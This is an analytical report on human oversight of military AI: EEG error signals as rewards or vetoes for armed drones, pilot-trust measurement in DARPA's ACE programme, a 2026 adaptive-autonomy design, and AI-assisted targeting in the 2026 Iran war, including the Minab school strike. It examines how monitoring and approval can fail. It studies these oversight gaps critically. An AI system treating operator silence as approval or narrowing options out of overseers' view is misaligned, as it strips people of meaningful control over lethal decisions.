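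With an armed drone, an error response to a correct decision could be fatal. Suppose the operator mistakes a farmer's pickup for the vehicle he has been tracking and expects a strike. The drone's software detects a child beside the pickup and holds fire. This surprises the operator, and his brain may produce an error response. In the first Baxter experiment, an error response made the machine switch to the other option. Under that rule, the drone would fire. If the response served as a reward signal, it would penalise the drone for holding fire.

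Now suppose the software also misses the child, and the drone attacks. The operator sees what he expected and produces no error response. Even when he does notice a mistake, his response may be weak if the drone has made the same one several times that week, because the response shrinks as errors become frequent.

Research on a task close to a military one suggests that the brain's error response could easily be absent when it matters. Baker, Hinton and colleagues, including a researcher from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had 17 people in virtual-reality headsets look through a drone's camera (*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, 2025). Participants had two and a half seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. The colour of the aiming mark showed an AI's answer, which was sometimes wrong. In dim scenes where the AI was wrong, the average participant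 was right only 43.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Participants who resisted the wrong advice showed a sharp response over the front of the brain around when they pressed the button. The response was weaker in those who followed the advice. Baker and colleagues interpret the weaker response as a failure to notice the conflict between what participants saw and what the AI indicated. A detector that relied on this response would therefore tend to miss cases where the human had accepted the machine's mistake.

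A different signal, EEG from the first 800 milliseconds, did better. It mostly reflects early visual activity. In a later computer simulation of teams of eight, a classifier using this signal was right 68.3 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 42.6 per cent for a majority vote of the same people. The brain may therefore register useful information that the person's answer leaves out. But the study tested no real teams, and the best individual participants did better still, at 82.6 per cent. Baker and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the classifier relied on, attributing its success to early vision in one place and to signs of mental effort in another. They propose a cautious use, in which the system would ask a team to think again when the EEG conflicts with its answer, and the people would still decide.

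### Aligning weapons with human norms

The brain reacts quickly, and often unconsciously, to breaches of social norms as well as to errors. Gielas suggests that training on these reactions might, in the best case, bring military systems closer to social and moral norms, but she stresses that the methods are at an early stage.

The idea has some merit. Nobody can list every case in which an attack would be wrong, but a soldier well trained in the law of war expects lawful conduct and would probably be startled by a drone that turned towards a marked ambulance. That reaction comes before rank or group pressure can keep the soldier quiet, so it could be a valuable prompt to stop and look.

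The error response is much weaker as a source of norms, because what people expect depends on what they are used to. In a unit that strikes often, restraint may be the surprising choice, and a machine trained on that unit's reactions would learn the unit's habits. Whether an attack is proportionate also depends on its expected military advantage and on who is inside the building. The operator may not know these things when the response occurs, and cannot find them out in half a second.

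The decoders can also fail to detect approval. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment with 13 students, whom the researchers selected for their similar views on subjects such as racism and women's rights. The students read statements one word at a time while the researchers recorded their EEG. In calibration, a decoder distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78 per cent accuracy, and factually wrong words from correct ones with 66 per cent. It did no better than chance at distinguishing statements the students agreed with from those they found objectionable.

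Even the 78 per cent may overstate how well the decoder works, since the charged words came at the end of sentences and the neutral ones did not. The failure on agreement matters more, because a reward has to be positive or negative, and a signal that shows only that something is morally charged can't determine which. Such a signal could at most justify slowing the machine down and asking someone.

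### False stops and false permissions

How much detector error a designer can accept depends on what the machine does with the signal. In the example of 1,000 actions, the detector causes 198 needless stops to catch eight errors, or about 25 for each one. If all stops are equally disruptive, the detector is worth having when a wrong action does more than 25 times as much harm as a needless stop. An attack on a family in a pickup does far more than 25 times the harm of a few seconds' delay. If each stop lasted 8.2 seconds, as a correction did in the drill experiment, all 206 stops would add up to 28 minutes.

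Salazar-Gomez and colleagues gave some thought to this balance. They set the decoder's dividing line to minimise the following cost, on the grounds that a missed error could injure someone:

cost = √[0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²]

The formula puts more weight on missed errors than on false alarms. But it uses rates, not counts, so it gives the same result whether the machine errs once in three actions or once in a thousand. A designer of a military system would have to multiply the expected numbers of missed errors and false alarms by the harm each one does.

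False stops can be dangerous. If a ship's gun pauses while a missile is approaching, the crew may die. An operator who has to clear 25 needless stops for each real one may also start clearing them all without looking. These are good reasons to keep such a detector off some weapons, or to have it display a warning without halting anything. They don't justify letting the signal authorise an attack, because a machine can usually resume after a false stop but a strike on the wrong vehicle can't be undone. The rule in the drill experiment therefore suits weapons too, provided that only a deliberate action can restart the attack. Such a veto would still need legal review along with the weapon.

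The absence of an error response is more tempting to use because it carries some information, though how much depends on how many of the errors the operator recognises. In the example, where the operator recognises all ten errors, only 2 of the 794 actions that the detector let through were wrong, or about 0.25 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all actions. If the operator recognises only five, the detector catches four of those and, through false alarms, about one of the rest, so about five wrong actions go ahead. If the operator recognises none, the detector lets through 800 actions, of which eight are wrong. That is the same 1 per cent error rate as for all actions, so the absence of a response provides no information about whether an action is wrong.

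When no error response is detected, the operator may agree with the machine, but it is also possible that the decoder missed a response, the operator was looking elsewhere, or the attack was wrong in a way the operator had come to expect. The machine cannot distinguish these cases from the EEG alone, and Kim's formulas treat them alike. When p is close to zero, the machine earns nearly the full reward, so an operator who has stopped paying attention can be counted as approving. A safer version would give a positive reward only if the operator had confirmed the action.

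People can consent by staying silent when they know what will happen if they do nothing and can object if they choose to. This is the case when a committee chair asks for objections and hears none, and similarly when a supervisor watches a weapon and can stop it. An error response does not give an operator that choice, because nobody can produce one at will. An operator who expected an attack but thinks it is wrong may have no way to make the EEG show that objection.

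An armed system that detects no error response should therefore stay in the state set by the last deliberate decision. If an attack needs approval, the system should keep waiting for it. If a commander accepts a system that treats the lack of an error response as approval, the commander and the designers should answer for the attacks that follow, not the operator.

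## Measuring pilots' trust in autonomy: Air Combat Evolution and a 2026 proposal

How readily people object to a machine depends partly on how much they trust it. A pilot who relies too much on an autopilot stops checking it and misses its faults, while one who relies on it too little keeps taking over from a capable autopilot and has less time for other work. DARPA made this problem a central part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme begun in 2019 in which AI flies a fighter jet in a dogfight while the pilot on board manages the wider battle.

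DARPA's *ACE* describes a hierarchy in which a human may choose the strategy, targets and weapons, and the software handles the manoeuvring. This division works only if the pilot doesn't have to watch the software constantly. DARPA (2020) quotes Tim Grayson, who directed the office in charge, as saying that the programme was ultimately about "teaching humans to trust autonomy". DARPA also wanted to calibrate pilots' trust, which is a different aim because calibration sometimes means lowering trust.

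SoarTech, the company DARPA hired to measure trust, used a definition that compares three probabilities of doing a task successfully: the machine's actual probability, the pilot's own, and the pilot's estimate of the machine's. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) takes this definition from earlier research by Okamura and Yamada.

too much trust: believed machine > pilot > real machine

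too little trust: believed machine < pilot < real machine

Suppose a pilot would handle a manoeuvre successfully 75 per cent of the time. If the autopilot succeeds 60 per cent of the time but the pilot believes the figure is 90, the pilot will wrongly leave it in control. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time but the pilot believes the figure is 50, the pilot will wrongly take over. However, the definition ignores the fact that a pilot who takes over has to drop the battle management, which may make it right to let a slightly worse autopilot fly.

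### What ACE measured

Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out an AI's control inputs so that the AI seemed to be flying to the pilot in the back. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the back-seat pilot's physiological responses. The researchers also began tracking the pilot's head and eye direction to compare time spent looking outside to check on the autopilot with time spent on the battle management task.

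DARPA's main behavioural measure was time per disengagement, the average flying time between occasions when the pilot took over. This figure is easy to record but hard to interpret, because it rises both when the software improves and when pilots become complacent. A programme that treats a longer time as success could therefore reward the excessive trust it is trying to prevent. In addition, some of the trust that the researchers measured may have been trust in the safety pilot rather than in the software.

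Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested objective measures of trust in autonomy with nine pilots in nine live-flight combat scenarios. In real time, they calculated disengagements, mental workload and how much the pilots checked on the autonomy, and they validated these measures against the pilots' subjective reports of trust. They left to future work the question of whether a given level of trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

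That gap follows from the definition. Gaze can suggest what a pilot believes about the autopilot, but without an estimate of the autopilot's real reliability, nobody can tell justified confidence from complacency. Workload is also ambiguous, because the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks could each raise it without a change in trust. Thompson (2022) set out to find how workload varies with these three factors in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*.

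SoarTech tried showing pilots how well the autopilot was doing. In a virtual-reality cockpit, one symbol showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position. A number gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third cue warned of violent manoeuvres. Pilots found the symbol useful, although some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute and useful only if reliable, and the manoeuvre warning did not fully work in time for the evaluation. The autopilot reassessed its situation several times a second, so the display had to slow the updates enough for people to follow.

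*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports the most recent result from work that ACE partly funded. Pilots again flew live combat manoeuvres under simulated autonomous control, with and without a system to help them divide their attention. With the system, their task performance and trust rose and their workload fell. Better performance and lower workload are clear benefits, but higher trust is one only if pilots had previously trusted the autopilot too little.

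DARPA also ran a trust test in simulators in January 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) said that trust-calibration flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly, would follow later that year. There are no clear public results from those flights. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the X-62A's dogfights, which is good evidence about the software but little evidence of whether the pilots would have noticed a fault.

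In all of this work, researchers used the measurements to keep a record or to change what the pilot saw. There is no public evidence that a trust reading controlled the aircraft or a weapon, and pilots could always take over. The same is true of the programme's successor. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI had flown a standard F-16 converted for such tests, with a switch that lets the pilot on board move between human and AI control. Patrick Highland, the officer now taking over the programme, was lead author of the 2022 trust study, but DARPA does not describe any trust measurement in these flights.

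### The 2026 architecture

As a next step, Samso Pericon proposes a design for software that would adapt to the operator's measured state and level of trust. The Naval Postgraduate School published the proposal in April 2026 in the proceedings of a symposium on military procurement. It is one consultant's work, not official policy, and no prototype or experiment supports it.

The design has 13 layers. The first layers collect mission information and readings from EEG, gaze, other physiology and behaviour. A signal-quality layer removes interference and applies "confidence gating", which prevents the system from acting on unreliable readings. The next layer estimates workload, attention, fatigue and stress as probabilities. The system then combines these estimates with an assessment of trust and mission risk to adjust the display or suggest moving a task. These changes must be reversible and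 recorded. The remaining layers cover cybersecurity, data handling, replaceable software and testing.

The system also checks the sensors against each other. If the EEG suggests overload but the operator's gaze and actions look normal, the system should not adapt, which would prevent some false alarms. But since bodily signals often disagree even when every sensor works, a strict check might prevent the system from helping much of the time, while a loose one would miss errors. Samso Pericon does not give a threshold for disagreement.

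Development would go through three phases, each with its own requirements.

| Phase | What the system does | What it has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Passive monitoring | Estimates workload, fatigue and vigilance | Reliable estimates despite movement, stress and noise |
| Bounded adaptive autonomy | Adapts information, alerts, task support and decision aids | Better performance without unsafe reliance or loss of human authority |
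| Secure neuro-interaction | Explores deliberate brain commands and possibly signals sent to the brain | Resistance to attack, a safe fallback and a practical benefit |

The system would stop adapting if the operator overrode it, signals were poor or conflicting, authentication failed, the software or display behaved suspiciously, or the mission entered a safety-critical phase. It would then keep essential data on the screen, log the event and ask the operator to confirm the return of control. These precautions are sensible, but an operator relying on the help would lose it in the most demanding part of the mission and also have to answer the confirmation request.

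The best part of the proposal is its fair test of the full system, which testers would compare with a conventional display and with workload aids that use no neural data, such as ones based on gaze or behaviour. If the neural version were not measurably better, it would stay in research, training or monitoring. Most of the Augmented Cognition results would have failed this test.

### Influence without authorisation

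The proposal's central limit is that cognitive-state data "should never directly authorize lethal or safety-critical action". The next sentence restricts the data to supporting uses, such as adapting the interface and allocating tasks, "unless separately validated and authorized under policy". Samso Pericon may only mean that each supporting use needs approval, but read literally, the exception would let a later policy permit the direct authorization banned in the previous sentence.

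Even without that exception, the limit leaves a large gap. Suppose the operator of four drones is studying a possible missile launcher on one video feed while another shows people entering the house next door. The system estimates that the operator is overloaded, so it hides the second feed, hands that drone to the software, and removes the option "look again from the north", leaving only "strike" and "continue search". The operator studies what is left and approves the strike. The system has kept to the limit, because the EEG was not used to authorise the strike. But if the decoder had classified the operator's workload as normal, the operator would have seen the people.

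Lukasz Kamienski, a professor of security studies, describes this risk in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, arguing that AI-neural interfaces can "filter, prioritize, and narrow options" while soldiers still feel in control. He is mainly concerned with devices that also stimulate the brain, but a display can filter, prioritize, and narrow options without doing so.

Every display leaves something out, and an overloaded operator could have missed the people on a full screen too, which is a good reason to simplify displays. However, engineers and lawyers can examine a fixed display before anyone uses it, and every operator gets the same one. An adaptive display may show two operators different parts of the same evidence because one of them slept badly or the decoder made a mistake. Manipulated operator-state data could also bias what they see.

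A Navy-funded experiment shows how far a signal can affect a mission without authorising anything. Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, had 21 people search for enemy ships in a flight simulator. An autopilot flew the aircraft and kept it out of range of the ships' weapons with this rule:

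rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here h is a measure of safety that is positive outside a weapon's range and zero at the edge. The rule limits how fast h can fall, and a higher α loosens the limit. When h is 10, it may fall by at most 1 per unit of time if α is 0.1, and by up to 100 if α is 10. A high α lets the aircraft approach faster and manoeuvre closer to the danger.

One version kept α at 0.1. The other raised it towards 10 while the operator looked at the main display and lowered it back towards 0.1 when the operator looked elsewhere. Missions took 367 seconds on average with the fixed rule and 241 with the gaze-based one, compared with 229 without protection. Both rules prevented almost all damage to the aircraft.

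The large saving in time may have nothing to do with attention, because the gaze-based rule was never stricter than the fixed one and was looser for much of the mission. A fixed α of 5 might have worked just as well, but the researchers did not test one. They also assumed that someone looking at the main display was attentive and understood the situation. That is doubtful, because people can look straight at something and fail to notice it (inattentional blindness).

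The operators chose where to send the aircraft, but their gaze also affected how closely it approached enemy weapons. The researchers gave them no visual cue that this was happening. Flying near a missile is surely safety-critical. If the aircraft had been hit while an operator stared absently at the screen, it would be unfair to blame the operator for a risk they had not knowingly accepted. Much of the responsibility would lie with whoever decided to treat a glance as a sign of vigilance.

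Reassigning tasks can also weaken an operator's judgment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do four jobs at once in a simple simulator: watching lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. When workload was too high or too low, the software took over or returned a job, either automatically or only if the aviator accepted its suggestion. The researchers, from an Army laboratory, estimated workload from a model of the tasks because they considered it technically infeasible at present to use noisy physiological signals to trigger these changes. Their judgment raises a concern about the 2026 architecture, which depends on using such signals this way.

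Aviators understood the situation much better when they could decide on each handoff, and they spent less time checking the automated tasks. Deciding did not significantly increase their workload. In Bailey and colleagues' earlier experiment, people who had to call for automation themselves reported a higher workload, so it may help if the software proposes the change and the person only has to agree.

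A display that gave more detail about what the automation was doing increased workload and reduced understanding. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend a sparser display with voluntary handoffs, and explanations mainly in training or on request. This is good advice for a fuel pump but harder to accept before an attack, because an operator who agrees to hand over a drone without knowing why may also not know what they will stop seeing.

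Under a stricter limit, the system's reading of the operator's state could not change the evidence or the options available at the moment of approval. To meet it, designers could forbid the system to hide people near a target or the option to wait, and have it restore the full display before the operator decides. Samso Pericon's rule that adaptation stops in safety-critical phases would partly meet this limit. But if adaptation stops only as an attack begins, the operator still won't know what the display left out over the previous ten minutes, so the operator also needs a list of what was hidden and time to review it.

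### Current monitoring projects

Most of the monitoring that the US armed forces now pay for is much more modest. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports on a $1.2 million Air Force study with Neurable, a start-up that makes headphones with EEG electrodes, to find out whether the headphones can track service members' cognitive fitness much as a smartwatch tracks physical fitness. Air Force Research Laboratory officials told Marine Corps Times that the technology might be useful inside and outside the cockpit. This could include later uses in flight, but it is not a plan to connect the headphones to an aircraft.

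The Army paid Neurable about $1.9 million for an earlier project, *Decoding Cognitive Fatigue* (2023), which ran until March 2025. The government redacted the public summary, so only the title indicates that the project aimed to use EEG to improve soldiers' performance. Neurable has also monitored people exposed to explosions in training. NextGen Defense reports that in one case slow brain activity increased about 10 minutes after a blast. This monitoring is meant for health and safety on training ranges, but any such record of a soldier's brain raises privacy questions.

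Other projects are for training or equipment design. Arctop (2024) won a $1.25 million Air Force contract for simulations that adapt to a trainee's brain signals, so the signals affect what happens, but only in an exercise. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) uses wearable sensors to study how crews cope with military equipment so that engineers can improve it. According to GTRI's *Wearables Help Move Cognitive Workload Studies to the Field* (2025), the institute funds the research itself. In one test with 10 people, a sensor measuring blood oxygen in the brain could still detect mental effort in simulated helicopter turbulence, which is encouraging for the first phase of Samso Pericon's plan.

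Aptima comes closest to linking a monitor with autonomy. In January 2025, it announced a wearable sensor that assesses whether aircrew are ready to fly (Aptima, 2025). A second project is a helmet system for the Army's next generation of helicopters. Aptima (2025) says pilots' health and performance need real-time monitoring so that "either pilot or aircraft can intervene when necessary".

None of these projects has a publicly known connection to weapons. An aircraft that intervened because of a helmet reading would still be doing more than ACE is known to have done with its trust measurements. Levelling off a helicopter is easy to justify when the pilot has lost consciousness, and a conscious pilot should be able to cancel the manoeuvre at once if the reading is wrong. The same reading would not justify the aircraft continuing an attack that the pilot had started.

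## Explicit approval under time pressure: AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The fair comparison for an implicit signal is with explicit approval as armed forces practise it, often in a hurry and from a list that somebody else drew up. An implicit signal compares badly with approval by an operator who weighs the evidence and feels free to refuse. The best-documented recent case of approval under time pressure is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. As far as is publicly known, nobody measured the brains or eyes of the people who approved its targets.

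### The Maven system and the pace of strikes

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It called them all legitimate military targets, but *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

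US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It began in 2017 as a project to search drone video for militants' hideouts. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications on one map, and proposes which unit should attack a target, from which direction and with which munition. In late 2024 the military added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders could then have the system list targets by type, rank them by importance and, after a strike, draw up a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders once consulted eight or nine systems and could now go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system".

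Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting. Commanders may make the final choice, but a commander with a thousand candidates and little time will mostly consider the ones at the top of the list, so the ranking matters a great deal. Maven takes no readings from its operators, but it shapes what they see, much as an adaptive display would.

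Faster targeting also creates demand for even faster targeting. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said that commanders were "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156, including 120 children, to more than 175. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that missile fragments and a video of a strike on the naval base next door point to the Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to use in this war. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that President Trump nevertheless said in June, "I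 don't think it was us."

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. Three years later, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military's database still listed the site as a base. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes, but they never reached the database.

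According to Harici, a Turkish news site relaying CNN, the software for preparing targets contained warnings about outdated intelligence, and a target needed a senior officer's approval to join a strike list. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Cohen reports that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

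If these anonymous accounts are right, the officers approved the strike deliberately and could have refused. Their approval still fell short of explicit judgment, because they did not understand that the strike they were authorising on a naval base would hit a school.

Officials and companies have mostly blamed people for the mistake. Former officers interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the compound would have come from a list compiled over decades that military lawyers could review. The military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would also have checked the site 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.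 According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

Other accounts give AI a larger role. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, and O'Connor cites press reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. The two explanations are compatible, since people may have left a bad entry in the database and fast software may then have helped turn it into a strike before anyone rechecked it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

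The evidence that would settle the matter is still secret. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the relevant imagery. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. More than two dozen senators demanded the findings in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released them. The public therefore doesn't know who approved this target, how long they spent on it, what was on their screen or whether Maven had ranked it.

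Central Command has tightened its procedures and, with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, made dozens of changes to the software. It can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases. Better warnings are welcome, though commanders at Minab reportedly went ahead despite the warnings they had.

### How long a reviewer has

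On 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed the speed of AI-assisted targeting before the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that she doubted whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes. The person who formally decides may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system.

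How much time reviewers had in the Iran war is unknown, because the number of reviewers is not public. The following calculation is only an illustration:

seconds per target = 86,400 × reviewers on duty ÷ (targets per day × checks per target)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and "on duty" means at work at any given moment, so a post staffed around the clock needs several people. With one check per target, the average times are:

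| Reviewers on duty | 1,000 targets a day | 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |

If two people have to check every target, these times halve. Reviewers also have less time than the average when targets arrive in bursts. If 100 targets reach ten reviewers at once and the commander wants them back in 20 minutes, each reviewer has two minutes per target.

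A reviewer with a recent photograph might notice a new fence in fourteen minutes, or even in two, but no amount of time would help if the only photograph predates the fence. The compound in Minab had also been on file for years, so it could have been reviewed before the war began.

The pressure probably came from the work needed to check the warnings. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 planned targets carry a warning and that an analyst needs two hours to check each one. That makes 400 hours of work, or 40 hours for ten analysts on duty around the clock. A commander who wants to attack tonight will be tempted to bypass the warnings, but could instead attack the other 800 targets and leave the flagged ones for later. Waiting has a military disadvantage, since an enemy may empty a base once the war has started, but only a fifth of the targets would have to wait.

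### Automation bias

Time pressure also affects how people use the minutes they have. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey explains this using psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning works well for routine tasks, but it leads people to suppress doubt, readily invent causes and intentions, favour evidence that confirms their beliefs and overlook missing evidence. A reviewer who sees a walled compound labelled "naval base" may mistake a playground for a parade ground and never wonder why there is no recent photograph. Deliberate reasoning could correct such errors, but it takes effort that a tired reviewer with a long list of targets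 can't easily make.

The effect can be strong under time pressure. In the drone-camera experiment by Baker and colleagues, people who got wrong advice from the AI in dim scenes did worse than chance. Officers who study a file for ten minutes instead of a few seconds should do better, but how much better is uncertain.

Deferring to the machine does the most harm when people are more accurate than it is. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. An analyst who accepted every label from that version would have lost about 24 percentage points of accuracy. The software has changed since then, so these figures cannot be applied to the Iran war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026)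 examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

Automation bias explains only part of what reportedly happened in Minab, where commanders trusted a database entry but dismissed the software's warning about it. People under a deadline may accept whatever lets the work continue and discount whatever would delay it, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. This can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

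These failures are a strong reason not to treat a click as proof of judgment, but they give little reason to replace the click with an implicit signal such as a brain response. A brain response to an old picture of the compound would have carried no information about the picture's age, and it would have occurred before anyone could ask how old the picture was.

### Predicting awareness from the body

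Monitoring might be more useful as a check on the person who approves a target, but it would have to detect whether that person understands the situation. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness and divide it into three levels: perceiving the important things, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In the Minab case, a reviewer with all three would have seen the building, realised that it was a school and expected children to be inside on a school day.

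Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to predict all three levels of situation awareness. They had 31 people do four flight-like tasks at once for 24 minutes while sensors measured their brain activity, eyes, heart, skin and breathing. About every two minutes, the screen went blank and the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. They might have to say whether a pump was on (perception), whether a tank was filling or emptying (comprehension), or whether the tank would run too low within 30 seconds (projection).

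The researchers then predicted the scores from the physiological signals and tested the predictions on data they had held back. They used this measure:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average score)

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that guessing the average every time would have worked equally well.

| Questions about | One model using all the sensors | A separate model for each sensor, then combined | EEG and eye tracking only |
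|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals carry information, since models trained on shuffled scores did worse every time. But the models left most of the variation in scores unexplained, and comprehension, which matters most for an approval, was the hardest level to predict for the first model and for the one with only two kinds of sensor. Smith and colleagues concede that the information "may not yet be useful at an engineering level", meaning for stepping in while someone is working.

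Two features of the method make the results less applicable to a single approval. The models were trained on other data from the same people, so they might do worse with a new operator. The researchers also averaged each score over three consecutive trials, or about six minutes, because one set of questions was too unreliable. Neighbouring scores therefore shared some answers, which may have made the held-back data easier to predict. A reviewer could approve several targets in six minutes, and the average would not show which ones the reviewer had misunderstood.

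Even perfect prediction would not show whether an operator understood conditions beyond the displays, because the questions tested only knowledge of the simulator, where nothing existed beyond the displays. A targeting officer could remember every detail of the file on Minab without knowing whether the file was accurate.

Attention can also rise while understanding falls. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. With the drone, participants reported a higher workload and lower overall awareness, and said they devoted more attention to the task but understood less of it. When they had only screens, their average rating for attention and mental capacity rose from 4.5 with the car to 5.1 with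 the drone, while understanding fell from 5.0 to 4.3. A monitoring system that measured only attention could have wrongly rated them as better informed with the drone.

A vibrating vest that indicated the location of the danger raised overall awareness without significantly adding to workload, so a better display may help more than a better sensor. However, Wang and colleagues did not record physiological signals, and their study cannot show how accurately a machine would detect poor awareness. Their scores come from questionnaires, and they cite earlier work in which such self-ratings followed people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. The drone task also had 14 possible hazard positions, while the car task had only eight, so the difference in results may not be due to flight itself.

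### Blocking an approval

A targeting system could use operator monitoring to hold back doubtful approvals. For example, the approve button might work only after an eye tracker has recorded the operator looking at the newest image, its date and any warnings, and only while the operator's estimated workload is below a limit. There is no clear public evidence that any armed force has such a rule.

An advantage of the signal is that it could only delay an attack, which a person would still have to authorise. A false alarm about overload would send the target to a second reviewer. The delay would probably do little harm if the target were a fixed building, but it could lead to deaths if the target were a missile launcher about to fire.

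Eye tracking is most informative when it shows that a reviewer did not look at something. A reviewer whose eyes never reached the date of the image probably approved the strike without considering the date, unless a colleague had mentioned it. Looking at the date shows some visual attention but doesn't prove that the reviewer understood it. If the approval button unlocked only after reviewers had looked at certain boxes, they would also soon learn to sweep their eyes across those boxes.

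Overload is a good reason to doubt an approval, but reviewers who accept every suggestion have an easy job, so their workload may look ideal. The workload limit could therefore stop a conscientious reviewer who is struggling with a difficult case and let the one with the worst automation bias continue.

Neither part of the rule would clearly have saved the school. Commanders who knew about the warnings and bypassed them could have satisfied the rule by looking at them first, and a reviewer who calmly studied the outdated entry would also have passed. A simpler rule that blocked any target whose newest image was older than a set limit, until an analyst added a recent one, would have addressed the problem more directly and without sensors.

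The military could also check whether a reviewer has understood the evidence by asking questions about it. Smith and colleagues want physiological signals because nobody can pause a real flight to question the pilot, but approval of a strike on a fixed building can usually wait half a minute. The software could display questions about how old the newest image is, what the nearest civilian building is and what finding would make the reviewer call off the strike. At 30 seconds per target, answering them for 1,000 targets would take just over eight hours in total, or 50 minutes for each of ten reviewers.

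The answers would be better evidence of understanding than an EEG if someone checks them against a source other than the target file. Commanders could still bypass the questions, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings. The software could make that harder by requiring a written reason and the agreement of a second officer who is not responsible for filling the strike list.

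## What doctrine and rules mean by human judgment

Clicking an approve button shows little about what the person understood. Armed forces still need rules that engineers can follow and testers can check, and these rules describe the human's part in general terms such as judgment, control, oversight and involvement. Most of this wording comes from debates about weapons that attack without any human input. A weapon that acts on an implicit signal has human input that the person did not mean to give, and the official wording often leaves open whether such input counts.

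### Directive 3000.09

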